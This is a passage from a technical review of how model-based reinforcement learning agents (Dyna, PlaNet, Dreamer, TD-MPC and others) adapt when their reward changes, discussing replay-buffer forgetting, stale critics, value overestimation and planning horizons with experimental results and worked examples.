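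The researchers then replaced the linear functions with neural networks. Even after they tuned the buffer size and sampled rewarding transitions more often, the agent learned only a poor policy for the new task. With longer training, its model completely forgot the reward at exit 2.

### If the user supplies the new reward

Agents in the LoCA setup have to discover that the reward has changed, whereas a user who deliberately replaces the objective can supply the new reward immediately. This removes some, but not all, of the causes of failure that Wan and colleagues identify.

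| Failure mode | Effect in the test | If the user supplies the new reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent updates values only at states it visits | Values elsewhere stay stale | Remains, unless the agent also updates other states |
| The model's predictions assume the old policy | The planner cannot evaluate new behaviour properly | Remains, because the predictions still include old actions |
| A large replay buffer mixes old and new rewards | The reward predictor learns an average | Relabeling the old rewards removes it |
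| A small replay buffer loses data from other regions | The network forgets those regions | The user can keep a large, relabeled buffer |

In Reacher, the user could replace every stored reward of 4 with a 1 and keep the rest of the data. Since the arm still moves the same way, PlaNet would probably adapt well after retraining its reward predictor on the relabeled data. DreamerV2 would also have to retrain its actor and critic. MuZero would have to rerun its search, because relabeling doesn't change the stored search values or action probabilities.

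In another respect, LoCA is easier than many real changes of objective. The agent first trains from points all over the environment, so it has already experienced the route to exit 2. A user's new objective may require the agent to reach states that it never visited under the old one.

### Forgetting only outdated data

The remedy that Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues propose is to delete old data only near new observations. An ordinary replay buffer removes its oldest entry when it is full, wherever that entry came from. Their local forgetting buffer works as follows:

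1. At the beginning of training, the agent explores at random. A network learns to give similar codes to states that are one action apart and more distant codes to other states.
2. When a new transition arrives, the buffer finds all stored transitions whose starting states have similar codes.
3. If that neighbourhood already contains a set number of transitions, the buffer deletes the oldest one there and adds the new one.

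During local training, this replay buffer replaces old rewards near exit 1 and leaves data from elsewhere untouched. With this buffer, a neural network version of Dyna adapted on Mountain Car and in a small grid world. On Mountain Car, the buffer stored about 30,000 transitions, compared with 4.5 million for the best ordinary buffer, which Dyna still failed to adapt with.

In the grid world, agents with the two largest ordinary buffers behaved near-optimally for a while, when new rewards outnumbered old ones near exit 1 and the buffers still held some data from the rest of the grid. Performance fell again as the remaining old data disappeared. A single evaluation during the near-optimal period could have made these agents look adaptive.

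PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from sequences of steps, so deleting single transitions would break up their data. The researchers instead kept the sequences and erased only the outdated reward labels, so each agent could still learn from the old data how the arm moves. Both agents then adapted on Reacher, and DreamerV2 also adapted when the target positions changed from episode to episode.

The researchers changed how the agents stored and sampled data but did not redesign the planner or the critic. DreamerV2 could therefore adapt despite its old critic, once its reward predictions were right and it could continue training in imagination. This supports relearning the value function inside the model, at least for short tasks. Reaching a target took about 25 actions on average, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues caution that longer tasks may also require changes to DreamerV2's planning. Their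 method assumes that random exploration covers the relevant states and that the environment's dynamics stay the same.

### Separate models for separate regions

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) divides the model as well as the data. Its agent groups states by the rewards it receives in them. In every run, it found three groups, one for each rewarding area and one for everywhere else. The more efficient version uses one dynamics network for all groups and a separate reward head for each.

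When a classifier detects an unusual reward, the agent clears the stored data for the affected group. It then freezes the rest of the model and retrains only that group's reward head. The value function continues to train on predictions for all three groups, so the values of states the agent is not visiting can also reflect the new reward.

Agents based on Dyna, PlaNet and Dreamer all adapted with this method, much faster than with local forgetting. The version with separate reward heads needed about as much memory and time as an ordinary agent, while keeping three complete models took three times as much. Alver and colleagues saw a similar pattern both when rewards were noisy and when the area around exit 1 also became slippery after the change.

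Retraining one reward head in an otherwise frozen model is close to replacing only the reward predictor. But the agents with a value function kept updating it, so their success does not show that a stale value function is safe. Grouping states by reward also suits an environment with three clear reward levels better than one with a continuous reward, such as one based on walking speed or energy use.

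### Evidence from newer agents

Nobody appears to have published LoCA results for agents introduced in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent experiment changes the physics but not the reward. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) trained DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, to make a simulated two-legged robot walk. Yang then either doubled gravity or halved the motors' strength, and compared three responses. The table gives the average return in two periods after the change.

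| Response | Gravity: first 30,000 frames | Gravity: next 60,000 | Motors: first 30,000 frames | Motors: next 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep training on all data | 268 | 256 | 172 | 173 |
| Reset the dynamics model | 171 | 441 | 183 | 440 |
| Discard old data, keep the model | 323 | 459 | 278 | 467 |

Old data again prevented recovery. Discarding it worked at least as well as resetting the model and avoided the initial drop in performance after a reset. The agent kept its actor and critic in all three cases, so the outdated critic did not stop it from recovering much of its performance. These results are averages of three runs from the same trained agent on one task, so it is unclear how well they generalise.

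Discarding old data hurt performance when the change was smaller. With gravity at 1.5 times its original strength, the agent that kept all its data returned to its earlier level of about 900, while the agent that discarded old data levelled off at about 716 because much of that data was still useful.

When the reward changes, the user usually doesn't face this choice, because they can relabel the old data with the new reward. Relabeling could not have fixed Yang's old transitions, because they recorded the robot moving under the wrong physics.

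However, relabeling doesn't add missing experience. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that Dreamer agents adapt slowly partly because their data come mostly from states that a good policy for the old task visits, so their world models help little when that policy stops working. It proposes selecting different training data for the world model and the policy, which improved adaptation over standard Dreamer in tests where the environment changed.

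### People also combine planning with old values

People seem to use a similar mixture of short plans and stored values. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues call this strategy "plan-until-habit" in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (2016). In it, a person simulates the first k steps, adds up the expected rewards and adds a value remembered from past experience. A planner with a learned terminal value calculates its score the same way.

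They tested it with a game in which two successive choices led to one of four final states. Each choice had its usual result 70 per cent of the time and a rare one otherwise. Only one final state contained a reward, which stayed there for about five rounds on average and then moved. Fifteen people had 2 seconds for each response, and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds.

The strategies lead to different choices when a player reaches the reward through a rare result of their second choice. A player who plans all the way to the end works out that the other branch of the game usually leads to that final state, and switches branches. A player who plans one step and then relies on remembered values returns to the same branch, because it has just led to the reward.

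A mixture of full planning and plan-until-habit best fitted both groups' choices. The group with less time relied more on remembered values. Planning one step ahead and ignoring everything afterwards could not explain the results, because the first step never brought an immediate reward, so both options would have seemed equally good.

The parallel with artificial planners is limited because the players' goal was always to collect points. The reward kept moving, so remembered values could become outdated, but the goal itself never changed. Keramati and colleagues show that people combine planning with remembered values and rely more on those values when they have less time, but did not test how quickly people correct them after their goal changes.

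## How much TD-MPC-style planners depend on their old critic

The LoCA experiments provide little evidence about planning with an old critic, because PlaNet has no critic and Dreamer doesn't plan when it acts. TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 score short plans with a reward predictor and add a critic's estimate at the end, so they can combine a new reward with an old value. The direct test would be to replace the reward predictor of a trained agent, freeze its critic and measure how well the agent performs the new task. None of the experiments below does this, so the evidence is indirect.

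### The critic's share of a plan's score

TD-MPC plans 5 steps ahead with γ = 0.99, and TD-MPC2 plans 3 steps ahead with γ between 0.95 and 0.995. If an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step forever and its critic is accurate, the critic supplies a fraction γ^H of the plan's score, where H is the number of steps planned.

| Planner | γ | Simulated rewards | Critic's term | Critic's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
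| TD-MPC, H = 5 | 0.99 | 4.9 | 95.1 | 95% |
| TD-MPC2, H = 3 | 0.95 | 2.9 | 17.1 | 86% |
| TD-MPC2, H = 3 | 0.99 | 3.0 | 97.0 | 97% |
| TD-MPC2, H = 3 | 0.995 | 3.0 | 197.0 | 98.5% |

These shares don't measure the harm a stale critic would do, because the planner chooses by the differences between plans. Rewriting the score makes those differences visible. Let ℓ_t be the amount that the action at step t loses under the old objective:

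ℓ_t = V_old(s_t) − [r_old(s_t, a_t) + γV_old(s_{t+1})]

If V_old is the exact optimal value, ℓ_t is zero for the best old action and positive for any worse one. In a deterministic environment, the stale score of a plan is then

V_old(s_0) + Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} γ^t [r_new(s_t, a_t) − r_old(s_t, a_t) − ℓ_t]

The first term usually makes up most of the score, but it is the same for every plan. The ranking therefore depends on the total change in reward over the simulated steps, minus what the plan loses under the old objective. An old critic limits the planner only when the new task requires actions that scored poorly under the old one.

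The robot that must walk backwards shows how mild this can be. If it can change direction at once and standing upright had an old value of 100, each step forwards contributes −1 − 1 − 0 = −2 to the sum, standing still contributes −1, and each step backwards contributes 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The planner therefore chooses to walk backwards at any horizon, even though the critic supplies 95 per cent or more of the score.

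Now suppose the robot must lie down, with a reward of 1 for each step on the floor and 0 otherwise. If the old value of lying down was 0, a plan that lies down immediately scores 4.9 at H = 5, while a plan that stays upright scores 95.1, so the robot never lies down. The planner would need a horizon of 69 steps before the simulated rewards outweighed the old critic's value, whereas a planner with no terminal value would lie down with H = 1.

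### Where the old objective remains

Replacing the reward predictor changes a small part of the agent. The default TD-MPC2 has about 5.4 million parameters, of which 12 per cent are in the reward predictor and 69 per cent are in the critics and policy prior. The old objective can still influence a decision in several ways.

- **Terminal value.** When the planner refits its sampling distribution, it weights each of the best sequences by exp(0.5 × score). A sequence whose score is 10 points higher gets about 150 times the weight, so an error of that size in the critic can determine where the next round of search looks.
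- **Last action.** The policy prior supplies the action at which the planner evaluates the critic, and also the next action in the critic's training targets. If a user retrained the critic on new rewards but froze the policy, the critic would learn the repaired value V_old + G_old, not the best new value.
- **Candidate plans.** TD-MPC2 takes only 24 of its 512 candidates from the policy prior, but it keeps just 64 for refitting. If the old critic ranks all 24 among the best, they make up 38 per cent of the sequences that shape the next round.
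- **Latent state.** If the encoder discards a detail that the new reward needs, the loss that matches predicted to encoded latent states can't restore it, because the detail is missing from both.

*TD-MPC2* introduced log-transformed targets for its reward predictor and critics so that tasks with large rewards wouldn't dominate training. This doesn't protect the planner from a change in reward units, because it converts predicted rewards and values back to ordinary units before adding them, so the old critic's values are still on the old scale.

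Later versions store more of the old objective in the replay buffer. Boyalakuntla and colleagues record the total reward of each episode and train the policy to imitate actions more strongly when they come from high-scoring episodes. After a change of objective, a user would have to recompute these totals along with the individual rewards, or the policy would keep imitating whatever worked best for the old task.

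### Changing the horizon of a trained agent

Hansen and colleagues varied the planning horizon of fully trained TD-MPC agents without retraining them. On a task where a four-legged robot has to run, cutting the horizon from 5 steps to 1 caused no significant loss of performance and reduced the time per decision from 20 milliseconds to about 12. With a one-step horizon and a steady reward, the critic's estimate makes up 99 per cent of the score, so nearly all the guidance this agent needed evidently came from its critic.

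That result is a warning for anyone who changes the reward, because the same planner with H = 1 would use the new reward for only one step and then rely on the old critic to rank states. However, the experiment shows only that an accurate critic can replace four steps of lookahead, not how much those steps would help when the critic is wrong.

Other tasks depended more on planning. When the four-legged robot walked, more planning generally improved the results, although the agent could halve the number of search rounds without losing performance. On simpler tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart, the amount of planning made little difference. Acting from the learned policy alone was nearly six times as fast as planning but generally worse, and the gap was largest on robots with many motors.

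The policy already learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Planning's advantage over the policy could come from finding actions that the critic rates even higher, or from simulated rewards that correct the critic's estimates. Only the second would help against a stale critic, and Hansen and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate the two.

The comparison described earlier was with a planner that had the true simulator and no terminal value. That planner also looked further ahead, drew 200 sequences per round instead of 512, and used fewer rounds, so the comparison can't measure the critic's contribution. The main ablations in *TD-MPC2* can't measure it either, because every version still uses a terminal value. They vary the choice of policy, normalisation, the form of the prediction losses and the number of critics.

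### What the transfer experiments retrained

Hansen and colleagues' transfer from walking to running is closer to a change of objective. For both a two-legged and a four-legged robot, they started each running agent from the weights of a walking agent and otherwise trained it as they would from scratch. The agents that inherited all the weights learned considerably faster than those trained from scratch, so starting from the old critic at least did not seriously hinder learning.

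However, the critic, reward predictor and policy kept learning in every version, including those with a frozen encoder or frozen dynamics, so the critic could correct its old estimates, which a frozen critic can't do. Walking and running also both reward forward movement, so the higher values the old critic gave to upright, moving bodies were still useful.

The experiments that adapted TD-MPC2 to ten new tasks changed more of the task but also retrained the whole agent. For each new task, the researchers copied the task embedding of a related one. For example, running forwards with a simulated cheetah started from the embedding for running backwards, and locking a door started from the embedding for opening one. The critic therefore began each task with estimates for a different objective.

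Finetuning still achieved about twice the average score of training from scratch, within 20 episodes on the locomotion tasks and 100 on the robot-arm tasks. The benefit varied between tasks, and *TD-MPC2* suggests this was partly due to task similarity and weak performance on some of the original tasks. The researchers didn't try other pairings, so it is unclear whether starting from the code for the opposite direction helped the cheetah or just did no lasting harm.

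Task codes for similar tasks ended up close together, but *TD-MPC2* notes that the similarity reflected the robot's body and the objects more than the objective. A user who picks the closest code for a new task may therefore get a critic that suits the robot but not the new objective.

The offline finetuning experiments by Feng, Hansen and colleagues don't settle the matter, because the reward stayed the same.

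The published TD-MPC2 agents would allow a direct test without further training. Several were trained on 80 tasks, including running forwards and backwards with the same cheetah. One could give the critic and the policy prior the task code for running forwards, and give the other parts the code for running backwards. Comparing this agent with one that uses the backwards code throughout would measure the combined harm from an old critic and an old policy. Switching the critic's code and the policy prior's code separately would show which causes more of the harm. The test would leave out the problem of an outdated model, because all five parts learned both tasks.

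### Starting with a fresh critic

Discarding the old critic immediately harms planning in TD-MPC, because the agent plans as if it had no terminal value until the new critic has learned something. Hansen and colleagues set the last layer of a new critic to zero, so it initially predicts a value of zero for every state.

TD-MPC's standard training schedule would make this worse. The horizon starts at 1 and rises to 5 over the first 25,000 decisions, because the model is inaccurate early on and long plans would mostly reflect its errors. If a user reset only the critic and restarted this schedule, the planner would at first plan one step ahead and take no account of later rewards. After a change of reward, the old dynamics model may still be accurate, so starting with the full horizon or a longer one makes more sense.

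### Critic errors when the objective stays the same

The critic can be badly wrong even before anyone changes the reward. In *TD-M(PC)2*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the average discounted return that the learned policy earned over 100 episodes. The estimates were too high on all four tasks, and much too high for complex bodies.

| Task | Numbers in each action | Overestimate |
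|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, "slide" task | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

Lin and colleagues trace the errors to a mismatch between the planner and the policy. The planner collects the training data, so the replay buffer contains its actions, but the critic's targets use the action the policy would take next. When the buffer contains few such actions, nothing corrects an estimate that is too high. Training then shifts the policy toward the overrated actions, while the planner may still avoid them because it is guided partly by simulated rewards.

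A world with six states and two possible endings illustrates how lookahead can delay the correction of a critic's errors. Starting from one side, a planner with one step of lookahead always reaches the better ending, so it never visits the worse one or corrects the critic's overestimate of that ending's value. When the agent starts from the other side, the same error leads it to the worse ending. An agent without lookahead would have gone straight to the overrated ending and corrected the estimate.

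Planning could delay the correction of a stale critic in the same way. If the simulated rewards keep the agent away from states with outdated values, it collects no data there, and the errors remain until a different starting point exposes them. If the stale value is instead high enough to attract the planner, as beside exit 1 in the corridor, an agent that continues to learn there would collect exactly the data it needs to correct the error.

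The percentages in the table exaggerate how wrong the terminal value is for planning. Lin and colleagues compared it with the return of the learned policy, but the planner should use the best achievable value, which is higher. Also, an overestimate that is the same for every end state doesn't change how plans rank.

Even so, the errors seem to matter. The researchers added a term to the policy's training that favours the actions the planner had taken, which brought the value estimates closer to the real returns. The average score more than doubled on 13 humanoid tasks but improved only slightly on seven simpler tasks. The change affected the policy as well as the critic, so better value estimates may not account for the whole gain. A version whose policy simply imitated the planner did nearly as well on the two tasks where the researchers tried it.

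Lin and colleagues also derive that, compared with choosing actions by the critic alone, H steps of lookahead multiply the limit on the loss from value errors by at most γ^{H−1}. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.98 for TD-MPC2's three steps and 0.96 for TD-MPC's five. They attribute TD-MPC2's good performance on some tasks, despite its overestimates, to this reduction, but a guaranteed improvement of 2 per cent explains very little. A more likely reason is that many of the errors were similar across the end states the planner compared.

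Their remedy would also need adjusting after the objective changes. It stores the planner's action distribution with each transition and uses a term that keeps the policy close to it. Those distributions came from plans for the old task, so relabeling the rewards wouldn't update them. A user would have to rerun the planner on stored states or remove the term until the agent had collected new data.

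### Whether disagreement between critics reveals the problem

TD-MPC2 trains five critics, and their disagreement could serve as a warning that the terminal value is unreliable. Boyalakuntla and colleagues use it this way in PL-MPC, an agent built on Lin and colleagues' version. For each end state, they compute the standard deviation u of the critics' estimates and subtract a penalty from the terminal value:

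V_penalised = V − η(u) × u

The factor η rises from 0 to at most 0.5 as the disagreement grows relative to its recent average. At an average level of disagreement, the penalty is a quarter of the standard deviation.

They tested the penalty by removing it on the two humanoid tasks where PL-MPC had improved most over its predecessor.

| Task | Full PL-MPC | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing, hard version | 387 ± 255 | 206 ± 63 |
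| Hurdles | 466 ± 200 | 296 ± 21 |

The full agent succeeded in 19 per cent of episodes on each task, and the agent without the penalty never succeeded. These are averages of three training runs that varied widely, and the differences in score are only about 1.2 and 1.5 standard errors, so chance could explain both. The choice of tasks also favours the method, since PL-MPC as a whole scored lower than its predecessor on five of thirteen humanoid tasks.

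The penalty does not measure the error caused by a stale critic, even if it works well for ordinary critic errors. Critic i's estimate is V_old(s) + e_i(s), where e_i is its individual training error. The standard deviation across the five critics depends only on the e_i, because the stale error, V_old − V_new, is the same for all of them.

For example, suppose five critics give an end state values of 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, but its value under the new objective is zero. The standard deviation is about 1.5, so the penalty is less than 1 and the planner still uses a value of about 99. Adding more critics wouldn't change this. Boyalakuntla and colleagues describe disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty rather than a calibrated estimate of the critic's error.

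Disagreement between critics is more likely to show that a state is unfamiliar. Critics with different initial weights can produce very different estimates where they have little data, and a new task may well lead the agent to such states. But the penalty for disagreement makes those states look worse. If the five estimates are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, the planner may subtract about 15 points. The familiar states of the old task receive almost no penalty, so the correction can bias the planner further toward the old objective.

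A useful warning has to involve the new reward. For a stored transition from s to s′, a user can compute

d = r_new(s, a) + γQ_old(s′, a′) − Q_old(s, a)

where the old policy supplies a′. If the old critic was accurate and the environment is deterministic, d is exactly the change in reward, r_new − r_old. Small numbers can indicate large errors here. At γ = 0.99, a critic that is 50 points too high everywhere gives a d of only −0.5 at each step. Adding up the discounted values of d along a recorded trajectory gives a better idea of how far the old estimate is from the old policy's return under the new objective. It still says nothing about better behaviour that the data don't contain.

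### Reducing the weight of the old critic

A planner can give its terminal value partial weight. The robot-arm controller in *TACTIC* minimises the cost of its simulated steps minus λV, where V is a learned value of the predicted end state and λ is an adjustable weight. A user who suspects that V is out of date could lower λ without retraining anything.

Moderately reducing the critic's weight λ may not be enough at short horizons. In the example of the robot that must lie down, the robot lies down only when λ is below about 0.05 at H = 5, or below about 0.03 at H = 3. At such low weights, the critic also contributes almost nothing where it is still accurate. If the user has added a small energy penalty to a walking task, the same reduction would discard most of the robot's information about which postures lead to a fall.

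The maze ablation mentioned earlier compared the controller with and without its terminal value, using ten trials per version. It gives weak evidence that an up-to-date value helps and doesn't show what happens when the value is given an intermediate weight.

*TACTIC* also avoids some staleness by giving the value function the current goal as an input. The researchers trained the value function on recorded data. For long tasks, such as turning a manikin onto its side, the user supplies a sequence of subgoals. Moving to the next subgoal changes both the simulated costs and the terminal value. But a new limit on contact force would change only the simulated costs, because the limit is not an input to the value function.
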